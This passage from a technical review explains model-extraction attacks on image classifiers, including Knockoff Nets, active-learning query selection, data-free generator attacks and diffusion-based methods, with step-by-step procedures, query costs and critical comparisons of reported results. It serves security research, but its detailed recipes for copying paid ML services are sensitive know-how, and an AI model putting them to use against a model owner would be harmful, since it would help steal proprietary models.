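Orekondy and colleagues compared the category lists by hand to see how unrelated these images were. ImageNet has a matching category for 108 of the 256 objects (42%), 10 of the 67 indoor scenes (15%), 2 of the 200 birds (1%) and none of the stages of retinopathy. For OpenImages the shares are 44%, 6%, 0.5% and 0%. The figure for birds understates the overlap because the count ignores partial matches. For example, ImageNet has a category for hummingbirds, but none of the three hummingbird species the victim distinguishes counts as a match. ImageNet also has categories for finches, chickadees, jays and albatrosses. An attacker who picks ImageNet images at random therefore sends the bird classifier many birds, though few of the right species. Retinopathy is the only one of the four tasks for which the images were entirely unrelated, and it also has the lowest relative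 accuracy.

For the objects and the indoor scenes, Orekondy and colleagues also measured accuracy separately on the classes with and without a match in the student's images. The students did better on the classes with a match but still reached over 70% "performance" on the others. That figure is presumably relative to the victim, since no student trained on ImageNet or OpenImages got much above 70% on the indoor scenes overall.

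Sending out less of the posterior helped the owner only a little. In an attack on the 256-object victim with ImageNet queries, Orekondy and colleagues kept only the top few probabilities and set the rest to zero, or rounded them all. They compared the resulting students with one that had learned from full posteriors:

| What the student trained on | Accuracy compared with full posteriors |
|---|---|
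| Hard label only | 0.76x to 0.84x, depending on the query budget |
| Top 2 probabilities | 0.91x |
| Top 5 probabilities | 0.96x |
| All probabilities, rounded to two decimals | 0.99x |

So for this victim, most of the useful information was in the few largest probabilities, and the ratios between the tiny ones added almost nothing, as expected from the cross-entropy loss.

They also varied the student's architecture in attacks on two victims, a ResNet-34 and a VGG-16. AlexNet, the oldest and simplest of the seven students, did worst, and the largest, ResNet-101 and DenseNet-161, did best. A ResNet-34 student copied the VGG-16 victim about as well as a VGG-16 student copied the ResNet-34 victim.

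The victim in the last experiment was a commercial online service that takes a photograph and returns the probabilities of various facial characteristics. Such services charged $1 to $2 per 1,000 queries at the time. The researchers queried it with celebrity photographs from the public CelebA dataset or with faces cropped from OpenImages, and the students reached 0.76 to 0.82 times the service's accuracy for about $30.

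This result is weaker evidence than the price suggests. The attacker knew what the outputs meant and sent only images from the problem domain, faces, because the service returns nothing for an image without one. The researchers also had no access to the service's test data, so they made their own test sets of about 5,000 images by screening the service's answers by hand. If the screening missed one of the service's mistakes, a student that repeated the mistake could be counted as correct.

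### Why unrelated images can teach the task

Orekondy and colleagues show that the attack works but don't explain in detail how a photograph of a kitchen can improve a classifier of birds. The last layer of the network suggests an answer. All the earlier layers of a ResNet-34 turn an image x into a list of 512 numbers, its features φ(x), and the last layer computes the logits from them:

zₖ = wₖ·φ(x) + bₖ

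where wₖ is a list of 512 weights for class k and bₖ is its offset. Suppose for a moment that the student computes exactly the same features as the victim and lacks only the last layer. Taking the log of the ratio of two entries in the posterior then gives

ln(pᵢ / pⱼ) = (wᵢ − wⱼ)·φ(x) + (bᵢ − bⱼ)

This is the logistic-regression equation with φ(x) in place of the raw input, so precise posteriors for 513 sufficiently varied images are enough to find the 513 unknowns for each pair of classes. The images don't have to show birds. A photo of a kitchen works if its features differ enough from those of the other images. The student can then classify a wren correctly, even if it never trained on one, because it has the right weights for the wren's features.

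Real victims don't satisfy the assumption exactly. The owner's training adjusts all the layers, so the victim's features come to differ from the ImageNet features the student starts with, and the student has to learn this change too. But the argument still leads to two predictions that other experiments can test. First, the student should learn very little from images that all look alike, however many there are. Second, unrelated images should work much less well when the victim and the student don't start from similar features.

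*Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (Atli, Szyller and colleagues, 2019) first repeated the Knockoff Nets attack with 100,000 random ImageNet images, 100 from each category. The students' accuracy was close to the original results on the 256 objects (72.2% against the victim's 74.6%) and on birds (70.9% against 77.2%). On retinopathy, the student did worse than in the original attack, reaching 53.5% against the victim's 71.1%, or 0.75x. The attack also worked on two further tasks, with 94.8% against 98.1% on a set of 43 traffic signs and 88.2% against 94.6% on CIFAR-10.

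To test a badly chosen transfer set, Atli and colleagues replaced the ImageNet queries with photographs of retinas. Against the other four victims, the students' accuracy fell to between 3.9% and 41.9%. Most ImageNet pictures are as unrelated to traffic signs as retinas are, but retinas all look much the same, so the result is consistent with the first prediction.

The second prediction concerns the starting weights. In *Knockoff Nets*, victim and student both began with ImageNet weights, and the queries could come from ImageNet too. Oliynyk and colleagues count pretrained weights as part of the attacker's knowledge, which they say earlier work overlooked, because the images behind the weights may resemble those of the victim's task. Atli and colleagues removed this advantage by attacking two small networks that had started from random weights. Both of the students in their comparison had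 ImageNet weights:

| Victim | Victim's starting weights | Victim | ResNet-34 student | VGG-16 student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs, ResNet-34 | ImageNet | 98.1% | 94.8% | 90.1% |
| Traffic signs, 5 layers | random | 91.5% | 54.5% | 56.2% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-34 | ImageNet | 94.6% | 88.2% | 82.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 9 layers | random | 84.5% | 61.4% | 64.7% |

Using a VGG-16 student against a ResNet-34 victim lowered the student's accuracy by about 5 points. Switching to a small victim lowered the ResNet-34 student's accuracy by 40 points on traffic signs and 27 on CIFAR-10, far more than the drop in the victim's own accuracy. So a difference in architecture does little harm as long as both networks have learned from ImageNet. We would expect this from the argument about features, but the experiment cannot confirm that the starting weights are responsible, because the small victims also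 had fewer layers and a different training algorithm.

Two other results show that shared ImageNet weights are not necessary for a successful copy. Mazeika and colleagues trained their CIFAR victims and students from random weights, and the CIFAR-10 student still reached 0.96x with images from CIFAR-100. However, both networks had the same design, and the two datasets are similar sets of tiny photographs from the same larger source. In *Attackers Can Do Better*, students with ImageNet weights copied SimpleNet well even though it had started from random weights, but they learned from images of SimpleNet's own ten classes.

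These experiments suggest that the attacker needs either features similar to the victim's or images similar to the victim's training data. The attack fails badly when both are missing, as with the five-layer network for traffic signs. This is an inference, because the experiments differ in many other ways and none of them changed only the victim's starting weights while keeping the unrelated photographs.

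If it is right, the original claim holds for many victims but not all. An owner with only 6,000 photographs of birds almost has to start from public weights, which makes an attack with random web photographs a real threat. An owner with enough data to train their own network design from scratch is safer against that attack, but not against an attacker who collects suitable images.

### Coarser answers

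Atli and colleagues also found that hard labels hurt the student much more than *Knockoff Nets* had suggested, at least on some tasks:

| Victim's task | Classes | Victim | Student, posteriors | Student, hard labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retinopathy | 5 | 71.1% | 59.3% | 54.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 94.6% | 71.1% | 53.6% |
| Traffic signs | 43 | 98.1% | 92.4% | 91.6% |
| Birds | 200 | 77.2% | 54.8% | 18.0% |
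| Objects | 256 | 74.6% | 68.5% | 41.9% |

Atli and colleagues attribute the pattern to the number of classes, since a label leaves out more information when there are 200 alternatives than when there are five. The two largest losses, on birds and objects, fit this explanation. But CIFAR-10, with ten classes, lost 17.5 points, while the traffic signs, with 43, lost less than one. Atli and colleagues also describe the loss on CIFAR-10 as low or zero, which their own figures contradict.

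This table also disagrees with the main reproduction about students trained on posteriors. Their accuracy should be the same in both, but the table has 71.1% rather than 88.2% for CIFAR-10, and 54.8% rather than 70.9% for birds. The paper gives no reason. Independent results suggest that the table's figures for hard labels are too low. In *Army of Thieves*, Jindal, Goyal and colleagues trained students on hard labels for only 30,000 random ImageNet images, using victims of about the same accuracy, and got 75.6% on CIFAR-10, 59.0% on the 256 objects and 33.8% on birds. Hard labels therefore weaken the attack, especially on birds, but probably not as much as Atli and colleagues found.

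Despite the question in their subtitle, "Real Threat or Boogeyman?", Atli and colleagues don't conclude that the danger is imaginary. They argue that a realistic attacker often knows the victim's task and can get related images from public datasets, search engines or data vendors. They expect this attacker to be more successful and harder to notice, but give no accuracy figures for the case. The experiments by Mazeika and colleagues do, and the gain there ranges from 1 to 9 points. (Whether an attacker who already has such images still needs the victim is a separate question.)

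### Choosing which images to send

When an attacker pays for each query, random selection may waste money, for example by sending a bird classifier thousands of pictures of dogs. Orekondy and colleagues therefore also tried an adaptive attacker, who uses the victim's answers so far to decide what to send next. This attacker needs a category label for every image in the pool, such as its ImageNet category, but the labels don't have to match the victim's classes.

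The attacker keeps a number H(z), the potential, for each category z, and softmax turns the potentials into probabilities π(z) of choosing each category. After every choice the attacker queries the victim with a few images from that category and computes a reward r. If r̄ is the average of recent rewards, the potential of the chosen category changes to

H(z) + α (r − r̄)(1 − π(z))

where α is a step size that shrinks as the attacker returns to the same category. The other potentials move in the opposite direction. Suppose the pool contains birds, dogs and trucks, all with a potential of 0 and a probability of 1/3. The attacker picks birds, and the reward is 0.9 when the recent average is 0.5. With α = 1, the potential of birds rises by 0.4 × 2/3 = 0.27 and the other two fall by 0.4 × 1/3 = 0.13. The next choice is birds with a probability of 0.43, and dogs or trucks with 0.29 each. In the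 actual experiments the categories formed a tree, and the attacker chose a branch at each level, for example "animal" and then "bird".

The reward can combine up to three quantities:

- certainty, the gap between the victim's two highest probabilities, which was 0.59 for the photograph that the bird classifier took for a gadwall;
- diversity, which favours images that raise the average probability of classes the victim has rarely predicted of late;
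- loss, the cross-entropy between the victim's posterior and the student's, which favours images on which the two still disagree.

With the combined pool, Orekondy and colleagues used certainty alone. On birds the adaptive attacker reached 68.3% after 10,000 queries, the accuracy for which random selection had needed 60,000. After 60,000 queries the adaptive students had gained several points on three of the tasks:

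| Source of queries | Choice | 256 objects | 200 birds | 67 indoor scenes | Retinopathy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined pool | random | 76.6% | 68.3% | 68.3% | 48.9% |
| Combined pool | adaptive | 82.7% | 74.7% | 76.3% | 48.3% |
| ImageNet | random | 75.4% | 68.0% | 66.5% | 47.7% |
| ImageNet | adaptive | 76.2% | 69.7% | 69.9% | 44.6% |
| OpenImages | random | 73.6% | 65.6% | 69.9% | 47.0% |
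| OpenImages | adaptive | 74.2% | 70.1% | 70.2% | 47.7% |

The large gains all come from the combined pool, because it contains the victim's own training images and the attacker mostly chose those at first. Once those ran out, after about 2,000 steps in the attack on the bird classifier, the attacker turned to related categories such as ostriches. Rewarding certainty thus helps the attacker find the victim's training data in a large pool, which works only if the data is there. But the pool doesn't need to contain all of it. When the researchers left only a tenth of the overlapping images in the pool, accuracy on the 256 objects fell by at most 3 points.

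With ImageNet or OpenImages, the gains were mostly small. The largest was 4.5 points, on birds with OpenImages, where the adaptive attacker also needed only two-thirds as many queries as random selection to reach 57% accuracy. On retinopathy, the adaptive method did worse than random selection with two of the three pools, although Orekondy and colleagues write that it improved the students consistently for all four victims. They explain that the retinopathy classifier gave confident answers for every image, so the certainty reward was no use for separating good queries from bad ones.

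Rewarding certainty goes against the usual advice in active learning, the field that studies which examples to have labelled when labels are expensive. Researchers there usually choose the examples the model is least certain about, because a human expert's labels for those will improve it most. Orekondy and colleagues found that rewarding uncertainty performed poorly. A bird classifier is often uncertain because a photograph doesn't show a bird, and its prediction is then of little use.

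ActiveThief, an attack by Soham Pal and colleagues, uses a different form of active learning. The attacker trains a student on the victim's answers to a first batch of images, uses the student to choose the next batch, trains again, and repeats. One version picks the images for which the student's predicted class probabilities have the highest entropy. Another, called k-centre, picks images that are as different as possible from those already in the transfer set.

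*Army of Thieves* replaces the single student with five, on the grounds that one student trained on a few thousand answers is a poor judge of what to ask next. The five are an AlexNet, a ResNet-34, a DenseNet, a MobileNet and an EfficientNet, all with ImageNet weights. The attack of Jindal and colleagues runs like this:

1. The attacker sends 2,700 random ImageNet photographs to the victim and records the hard labels.
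2. All five students train on the answers.
3. The students classify the remaining photographs in the pool, and the attacker picks the 2,700 on which they are least certain as a group.
4. The attacker sends these to the victim, adds the answers to the transfer set and repeats the process until it has run for ten rounds.

The attacker uses another 3,000 queries to monitor the training, for a total budget of 30,000. To measure the group's uncertainty, the attacker can take the entropy of the five students' averaged posteriors (consensus entropy) or the entropy of their votes. If four students answer "ship" and one "truck", the entropy of the votes is −(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 0.50. It ranges from 0 when all five agree to ln 5 = 1.61 when all five differ.

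After the last query, the students can keep learning without the victim. The attacker looks for photographs that all five students label the same way with over 90% confidence, and that at least four of them still label the same way when the photograph is mirrored. The students then train on these photographs, using the labels they gave them.

Jindal and colleagues compared the methods on four ResNet-34 victims. Every attacker had the same pool of ImageNet photographs, 30,000 queries and only hard labels:

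| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 256 objects | 200 birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Victim's accuracy) | 92.2% | 61.4% | 78.4% | 77.1% |
| Random selection | 75.6% | 43.0% | 59.0% | 33.8% |
| ActiveThief, entropy | 74.2% | 40.6% | 54.1% | 29.4% |
| ActiveThief, k-centre | 74.2% | 42.3% | 58.8% | 34.6% |
| Army of Thieves, consensus entropy | 81.9% | 48.6% | 62.8% | 38.8% |
| Army of Thieves, consensus entropy and k-centre | 81.6% | 49.7% | 68.2% | 45.9% |

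ActiveThief did worse than random selection in seven of the eight comparisons. The entropy version did worse on all four tasks, which is consistent with what Orekondy and colleagues found, that uncertain images make poor queries. However, these results come from a competing team and cover only one pool and one budget.

*Army of Thieves* beats random selection on every task, but the table doesn't show how much of this is due to better queries. Its accuracy comes from a majority vote among five students, which usually improves accuracy by itself, while the other rows each use a single student. To separate the two effects, the table would need a row for five students trained on random images. Extra training on the students' own labels raised accuracy by between 0.1 and 2.0 points on the two CIFAR tasks but lowered it by about 2 points on the 256 objects, whichever measure of uncertainty the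 attacker had used.

Even the best of these students is much less accurate than its victim when the task is fine-grained and the victim returns only labels. On bird classification, *Army of Thieves* recovered 0.59x of the victim's accuracy with 30,000 labels, while Orekondy and colleagues recovered 0.89x with 60,000 posteriors for random images. The budgets and training settings differ, so the comparison isn't clean, but it suggests that the type of output the victim returns can matter more than which images the attacker sends.

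Researchers cannot say which attack makes the best use of its queries. Oliynyk and colleagues concluded in 2025 that only a small fraction of the 47 attacks they reviewed can be compared with one another, because the attackers differ in their data, in the outputs they receive and in what they know about the victim's architecture. A quarter of the combinations of these conditions that researchers have tried are covered by only one or two papers each, and several other combinations have not been studied. Beating ActiveThief is therefore weak evidence for a new method unless the method also beats random selection with the same images, starting weights and number of students.

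## Transfer sets built from generated data

The attacks described so far all need a pool of real photographs. An attacker who wants to copy a classifier of medical scans or factory parts may not find a suitable pool, and a badly chosen pool produces a poor student. In *Data-Free Model Extraction*, Truong, Walls and colleagues (2020) attacked a CIFAR-10 classifier with 95.5% accuracy. Their student reached 93.5% with images from CIFAR-100, at most 66.6% with photographs of house numbers, and at most 37.2% with handwritten digits.

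An attacker without any images can send the victim random noise, which works for some easy tasks. Truong and colleagues got over 84% accuracy with noise on SVHN, a set of photographs of house-number digits. *MAZE* (Kariyappa, Prakash and Qureshi, 2020) reports 77.7% on SVHN, but only 18.6% on 43 traffic signs and 10.0% on CIFAR-10, which is no better than guessing. Both teams therefore replaced the noise with images from a network that they trained during the attack. Researchers call such attacks data-free.

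### Training a generator on disagreement

A generator G is a network that turns a list of random numbers, z, into an image, G(z). Its weights start out random, so its first images are noise too. The attacker trains it alongside the student S, but in the opposite direction. If F is the victim and L measures how far apart two answers are, the objective is

min_S max_G E_z [ L(F(G(z)), S(G(z))) ]

where E_z is the average over random z. Training the student lowers the disagreement with the victim, and training the generator raises it.

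In the earlier training example, the victim's posterior for an image was (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and the student's was (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). The KL divergence was only 0.085, so the student has little left to learn from that image. If the victim returns (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) for another image and the student returns (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the divergence is 1.37. Training changes the generator's weights so that it produces more images like the second one. Once the student has learned to match the victim's predictions on those, training shifts the generator toward other images.

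The data-free attack is a variant of the generative adversarial network (GAN). In a GAN, a generator competes with a discriminator, a second network that learns to tell generated images from real ones. The data-free attack uses no real images, and the victim and student together replace the discriminator. The objective does not require the generated images to look like photographs.

One round of MAZE, the attack by Kariyappa and colleagues, goes like this:

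1. The generator makes 128 images. The attacker sends each one to the victim along with ten slightly altered copies, and uses the answers to change the generator's weights so that the disagreement goes up. This takes 128 × 11 = 1,408 queries.
2. The generator makes five new batches of 128 images. The attacker sends each image once, stores the answers and trains the student on them. This takes 640 queries.
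3. The student trains on ten batches of stored images and answers from earlier rounds, which takes no queries.

A round therefore uses 2,048 queries, and a budget of 30 million queries allows about 14,600 rounds. The third step keeps the student from forgetting what it learned early in the attack and raised its accuracy by 7.3% on average.

### Estimating the gradient from extra queries

The altered copies in the first step are there because the attacker cannot see inside the victim. Training the student doesn't require this, since the victim's answer to a given image stays the same when the student's weights change. Training the generator does. If θ stands for the generator's weights and x for the image, the chain rule gives

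∂L/∂θ = ∂L/∂x · ∂x/∂θ

The attacker owns the generator, so they can compute the second factor exactly. The first factor depends on how the victim's posterior changes with each pixel. Computing it would require backpropagating through the victim's layers, which black-box access doesn't allow.

Both teams estimate this factor by comparing the victim's answers to nearly identical images. This is zeroth-order gradient estimation, so called because it uses only the values of a function and not its derivatives. The attacker picks a random direction u, which is a list of small changes to all the pixels, and moves the image a tiny distance ε along it. If a step of 0.001 raises the disagreement from 0.08500 to 0.08502, the slope in that direction is 0.00002 / 0.001 = 0.02. Averaging over m random directions gives the estimate

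g = (1/m) Σᵢ d · [L(x + εuᵢ) − L(x)] / ε · uᵢ

where d is the number of values in the image and each uᵢ has length 1. The factor d is needed because a random direction captures, on average, only 1/d of the gradient. The method, known as forward differences, costs m + 1 queries per image, one for the original and one for each altered copy.

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so d = 3,072. Changing these values one at a time would give the whole gradient, but it would take 3,073 queries per image. A single update of the generator on 128 images would then take 393,344 queries, so 30 million queries would allow only 76 updates. Estimating the gradient directly for the generator's weights would take even more queries, because there are millions of weights.

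With so few directions, the estimate is very rough. The cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient, which would be 1 for a perfect estimate, is typically about √(m/d). This is 0.06 for ten directions and 0.02 for one, so the estimate is almost at right angles to the true gradient, but it still points toward increasing disagreement. To test whether this is what matters, Truong and colleagues used one direction and reversed the estimate at random half of the time. The student then never got above 20% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

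Kariyappa and colleagues repeated their attack with the victim's true gradients to measure how much the rough estimate reduced the students' accuracy. At budgets of 1.25 to 20 million queries, using the true gradients improved accuracy by 3.8% on average. At 30 million queries, the difference was negligible.

More directions give a better estimate but leave fewer queries for the student. With five student batches per generator batch, the student gets 71% of the queries when one direction is used and 31% when ten are used. On CIFAR-10, Kariyappa and colleagues found that using fewer than ten directions made the student worse, but Truong and colleagues reached 85% accuracy with 10 million queries using one direction and needed 20 million using ten.

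### How accurate the copies are

Neither team used any real images in these attacks, and both assumed that the victim returns its full posterior:

| Attack | Victim's task | Queries | Victim | Student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kariyappa and colleagues | Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 30 million | 91.0% | 82.9% (0.91x) |
| | SVHN | 30 million | 95.3% | 94.3% (0.99x) |
| | 43 traffic signs | 30 million | 97.4% | 88.3% (0.91x) |
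| | CIFAR-10 | 30 million | 92.3% | 89.9% (0.97x) |
| Truong and colleagues | SVHN | 2 million | 96.2% | 95.2% (0.99x) |
| | CIFAR-10 | 20 million | 95.5% | 88.1% (0.92x) |
| | CIFAR-10 | 30 million | 95.5% | 89.9% (0.94x) |

Kariyappa and colleagues also ran Knockoff Nets on the same four victims, using images from another dataset for each. MAZE did better on all but traffic signs, where Knockoff Nets reached 89.9%. Each Knockoff Nets attack sent the 50,000 or 60,000 training images of the other dataset, so MAZE used at least 500 times as many queries. The gap was largest on clothing, where the Knockoff Nets student reached 47.3%, but that attack queried the victim with handwritten digits, a poor match for the task.

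Even a few real images reduce the number of queries the data-free attack needs. When Kariyappa and colleagues gave the attacker 100 of the victim's training images to guide the generator, the students reached 0.97 to 1.0 times the victim's accuracy with 2 to 24 times fewer queries.

Truong and colleagues attribute much of their result to replacing the KL divergence as the loss. Its gradient shrinks towards zero as the student approaches the victim, which leaves the generator with almost nothing to learn from. They instead sum the absolute differences between the two models' logits, Σₖ |vₖ − sₖ|, whose slope stays the same however small the differences become. This change raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 76.7% to 88.1%. The logs of the victim's probabilities give its logits only up to a constant, which the attacker removes by subtracting the mean. This works because the logits of the victims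 they checked averaged almost exactly zero. Without the subtraction, accuracy fell to 73.2%.

The published MAZE result for CIFAR-10 is disputed. When Truong and colleagues tried to reproduce the attack from its description, their student reached only 45.6% accuracy. They report that Kariyappa's team declined to share its code. They also used a different victim and budget, so their lower result doesn't prove the original figure wrong. Some later comparisons use the 45.6% figure, which can make MAZE look much weaker than it does in its own paper.

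Truong and colleagues point out that the query counts in the table also exclude the queries spent on finding good training settings, to which the attack seems sensitive. An attacker with no real images has no test set for comparing those settings.

### Using the student's gradients instead

The attacker can use the student in place of the victim to generate images, because the student's weights are known and its exact gradients can be computed without querying the victim. *ES Attack* (Yuan, Ding and colleagues, 2020) starts with noise and alternates between training the student on the victim's posteriors for the current images and using the student to make new ones. In the better of its two versions, the attacker draws a random posterior, such as (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), and adjusts the pixels of a noise image until the student outputs that posterior.

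This attack also needs no real images, but it does need the victim's posteriors. When the student had the same architecture as the victim, its accuracy was 94.0% on SVHN (victim 95.4%), 90.4% on handwritten Japanese characters (victim 95.7%), and 84.6% on CIFAR-10 (victim 91.1%). On handwritten digits the student reached only 92.0%, compared with 99.0% when the transfer set was real images of the Japanese characters. Architecture mattered more than in the attacks with real photographs. A ResNet-18 student copying a ResNet-34 victim on CIFAR-10 reached only 62.7%, compared with 80.8% for a ResNet-34 student.

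Using the student's gradients becomes almost unavoidable when the victim returns only hard labels. Moving an image by 0.001 hardly ever changes its label, so forward differences would nearly always give a slope of zero. Sanyal, Addepalli and Babu (2022), in *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting*, therefore train the generator without the victim. A discriminator pushes its images towards a reference set, and a second term in the loss spreads them over the classes:

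Σⱼ αⱼ ln αⱼ

where αⱼ is the student's average probability for class j over a batch. With ten classes, this is 0 if the student is certain that every image shows the same class, and −ln 10 = −2.30 if all classes are equally common. Minimising it prevents the generator from making images of only a few classes, and raised the student's accuracy by about 6%.

The reference set can be photographs of unrelated things or computer-drawn triangles, rectangles and ellipses on plain backgrounds. With 8 million hard labels from a CIFAR-10 victim of 95.6% accuracy, the student reached 84.5% when the reference set was shapes, 92.1% when it was photographs from 40 unrelated CIFAR-100 classes, and 85.5% when it was photographs from only 10 of those classes.

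Using photographs instead of shapes made much more difference on a harder task. Against a CIFAR-100 victim with 78.5% accuracy, Sanyal and colleagues trained a student to 72.8% accuracy with CIFAR-10 photographs but only 43.6% with shapes, using 10 million queries each time. Most data-free successes are on tasks with ten classes, so this result gives reason to doubt that they carry over to tasks with more classes.

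### Searching a generator trained on other images

Bărbălău, Cosma and colleagues (2020), in *Black-Box Ripper*, start with a generator that has already learned to make realistic images from a proxy dataset, meaning real images of something other than the victim's task. They then search for inputs to this generator that the victim classifies with high confidence. To make one training image, the attacker

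1. picks one of the victim's classes and draws 30 random inputs z;
2. generates the 30 images and sends them to the victim;
3. keeps the 10 inputs whose posteriors come closest to complete certainty in the chosen class;
4. replaces the other 20 with copies of those 10, altered by random noise;
5. repeats the last three steps up to ten times, or until one image is close enough.

This evolutionary search needs no gradients, but it can take a few hundred queries for a single training image. Bărbălău and colleagues place no limit on the number of queries and assume the victim returns posteriors.

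One victim model classifies ten monkey species with 77.4% accuracy. With a generator trained on celebrity faces, the student reached 69.4%, compared with 57.3% without the search and 54.7% for Knockoff Nets. With a generator trained on cats and dogs, it reached 71.6%. In one search, leaves and branches gradually appeared around a generated cat until the victim assigned the image a 99.37% probability of being a common squirrel monkey. The final image doesn't show a monkey, but its texture and background resemble those in the victim's training photographs.

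The search helps most when the proxy images are few and unsuitable. Against a CIFAR-10 victim with 82.5% accuracy, cutting the proxy data from 90 CIFAR-100 classes to six lowered the student's accuracy from 79.0% to 69.9%. The same cut lowered the Knockoff Nets student's accuracy from 74.5% to 36.4%.

### What data-free attacks assume and what they cost

The term "data-free" covers all these attacks, although some rely on real images. In their review of 47 attacks, Oliynyk and colleagues found two definitions. The stricter one allows no real data at any stage. The looser one, which the review adopts, excludes real data only from the student's training, so the attacker may train the generator on real photographs or download one already trained on them. Oliynyk and colleagues note that an attacker who needs photographs for the generator has the same data requirement as one who sends photographs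 directly to the victim.

*Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting* counts drawn shapes as data-free because they involve no photographs, but *Dual Student Networks for Data-Free Model Stealing* (2023) objects that using them violates the truly data-free setting.

Yuan and colleagues convert their query counts into money using Amazon's prices, and their totals work out at $0.25 per 1,000 queries. Applying that rate to the other attacks gives:

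| Attack | Real images needed | Victim's answer | Queries | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knockoff Nets | sent to the victim | posterior | 60,000 | $15 |
| Truong and colleagues, SVHN | none | posterior | 2 million | $500 |
| Sanyal and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | none with shapes | hard label | 8 million | $2,000 |
| Truong and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | none | posterior | 20 million | $5,000 |
| Kariyappa and colleagues | none | posterior | 30 million | $7,500 |
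| Yuan and colleagues, SVHN | none | posterior | 120 million | $30,000 |
| Yuan and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | none | posterior | 750 million | $187,500 |
| Bărbălău and colleagues | to train the generator | posterior | no limit | not stated |

Yuan and colleagues argue that even their largest bill is much lower than the cost of hiring experts and collecting data from scratch. This is hard to believe for CIFAR-10, whose training set has 50,000 small photographs, because $187,500 comes to $3.75 per photograph. The argument is more plausible for data that an attacker cannot collect at a reasonable price, such as confidential medical images, but none of these experiments involved a victim model trained on such data.

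Most experiments in the review by Oliynyk and colleagues used fewer than 50,000 queries. Most of those that used more than one million were data-free attacks, and these attacks made at least 100 queries for every image in the victim's training set. The review also cites a survey of deployed models, most of which outsiders could not query at all. Unlimited access was the second most common answer, and some other models allowed fewer than 100 or fewer than 1,000 queries. Oliynyk and colleagues conclude that data-free attacks needing millions of queries do not appear to be a practical threat to complex tasks.

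These attacks may need even more queries on larger images. A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, a common input size for ImageNet classifiers, has 150,528 values, 49 times as many as a CIFAR-10 image. For the same number of random directions, the cosine between the estimated and true gradients would be about seven times smaller.

### Diffusion models and smaller budgets

Since 2025, several attacks have needed only thousands of queries or fewer. In *Attackers Can Do Better*, Oliynyk and colleagues claim the first data-free attacks with fewer than 40,000 queries. Their ResNet-18 copy of SimpleNet reached 78.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 45,000 generated images. It was less accurate than the best students from 2020 but took hundreds of times fewer queries. Starting from ImageNet weights may have helped, since the MAZE student started from random ones.

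Other attacks use Stable Diffusion, a public model that generates images from text descriptions. *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models* (2025) describes an attacker who writes prompts, generates 512 × 512 pixel images and sends each one to the victim once for a hard label. The budget is 5,000 queries for CIFAR-10 and between 30 and 1,000 for four subsets of ImageNet. At $0.25 per 1,000 queries, the largest budget costs $1.25. But the attacker has to know the victim's classes to prompt for them, which attacks based on disagreement don't require.

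*DiMEx* (Thesia and Suthar, 2026) searches Stable Diffusion's inputs without class-specific prompts. Thesia and Suthar point out that a generator with random weights wastes thousands of queries on noise before it makes anything useful, while a pretrained one produces realistic images from the start. Their attack looks for images on which the victim is uncertain, meaning that its posterior has high entropy. The attacker uses a statistical model of the results so far to choose each new input, then sends the victim a cluster of slightly varied images around it.

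With 2,000 queries, the student agreed with an SVHN victim on 52.1% of inputs, which Thesia and Suthar report as over 16% better than the best GAN-based attacks. This figure measures fidelity, not accuracy, and is far below what Truong and colleagues achieved with 2 million queries. Thesia and Suthar's description of the attack also has a gap, because it assumes that the victim returns only hard labels, but the search relies on the entropy of the victim's answer, which is always zero for a single hard label.

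The savings come largely from the real photographs that others used to train the image generator. This works well for house numbers, cars and birds, which are common in public pictures. But Truong and colleagues developed their attack for victims whose value lies in rare or private data, and a public image generator may have been trained on little of it. In their review, Oliynyk and colleagues also warn that pretrained generators are not equally available or useful for every task. The 2025 and 2026 attacks therefore make classifiers of everyday objects much cheaper to copy, but they don't show that the same is true of medical or industrial classifiers.

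## Test accuracy as the measure of a successful theft

Researchers have judged nearly all the attacks described so far by the student's accuracy on test images from the victim's task. This accuracy measures how well the student does the task, but not how much it learned from the victim or whether it behaves like the victim on other inputs.

### Accuracy, fidelity and transferability

Let F(x) and S(x) be the top class, without probabilities, that the victim and the student return for an image x. For a test set of N images xᵢ with true labels yᵢ, the student's test accuracy is

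a = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[S(xᵢ) = yᵢ]

where 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. Replacing S with F gives the victim's accuracy, v, and the ratio a/v is the relative accuracy. Fidelity compares the two models with each other instead of with the true labels:

fidelity = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[S(xᵢ) = F(xᵢ)]

Five photographs are enough to show the difference:

| True label | Victim | Student | Do they agree? |
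|---|---|---|---|
| wren | wren | wren | yes |
| finch | finch | finch | yes |
| robin | robin | robin | yes |
| heron | wren | heron | no |
| wren | wren | finch | no |

Each model is right on four of the five, so the relative accuracy is 1.00x. But they agree on only three, so the fidelity is 60%.

Transferability concerns adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to make a model change its answer. The attacker knows the student's weights and can use its gradients to make such inputs. Some of them will fool the victim too. For M altered images x′ⱼ that fool the student, meaning that S(x′ⱼ) ≠ S(xⱼ), the share is

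transferability = (1/M) Σⱼ 1[F(x′ⱼ) ≠ F(xⱼ)]

Transferability scores depend heavily on how much the attacker may alter each image. In their review of 47 attacks on image classifiers, Oliynyk and colleagues compared 12 papers that measure transferability and found maximum alterations ranging from 0.01 to 0.9. If pixel values run from 0 for black to 1 for white, a change of 0.9 can turn a black pixel almost white. A change that large could fool many classifiers even if the student had nothing in common with the victim. The review therefore concludes that the published scores are not comparable across attacks.

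### Whose test set it is

The test images and their labels belong to the victim's owner. In an experiment, the same researchers play both owner and attacker, so they can use this data to measure the student's test accuracy. A real attacker does not have the data and so cannot measure it. Oliynyk and colleagues note that even researchers may be unable to measure accuracy when they attack a commercial service.

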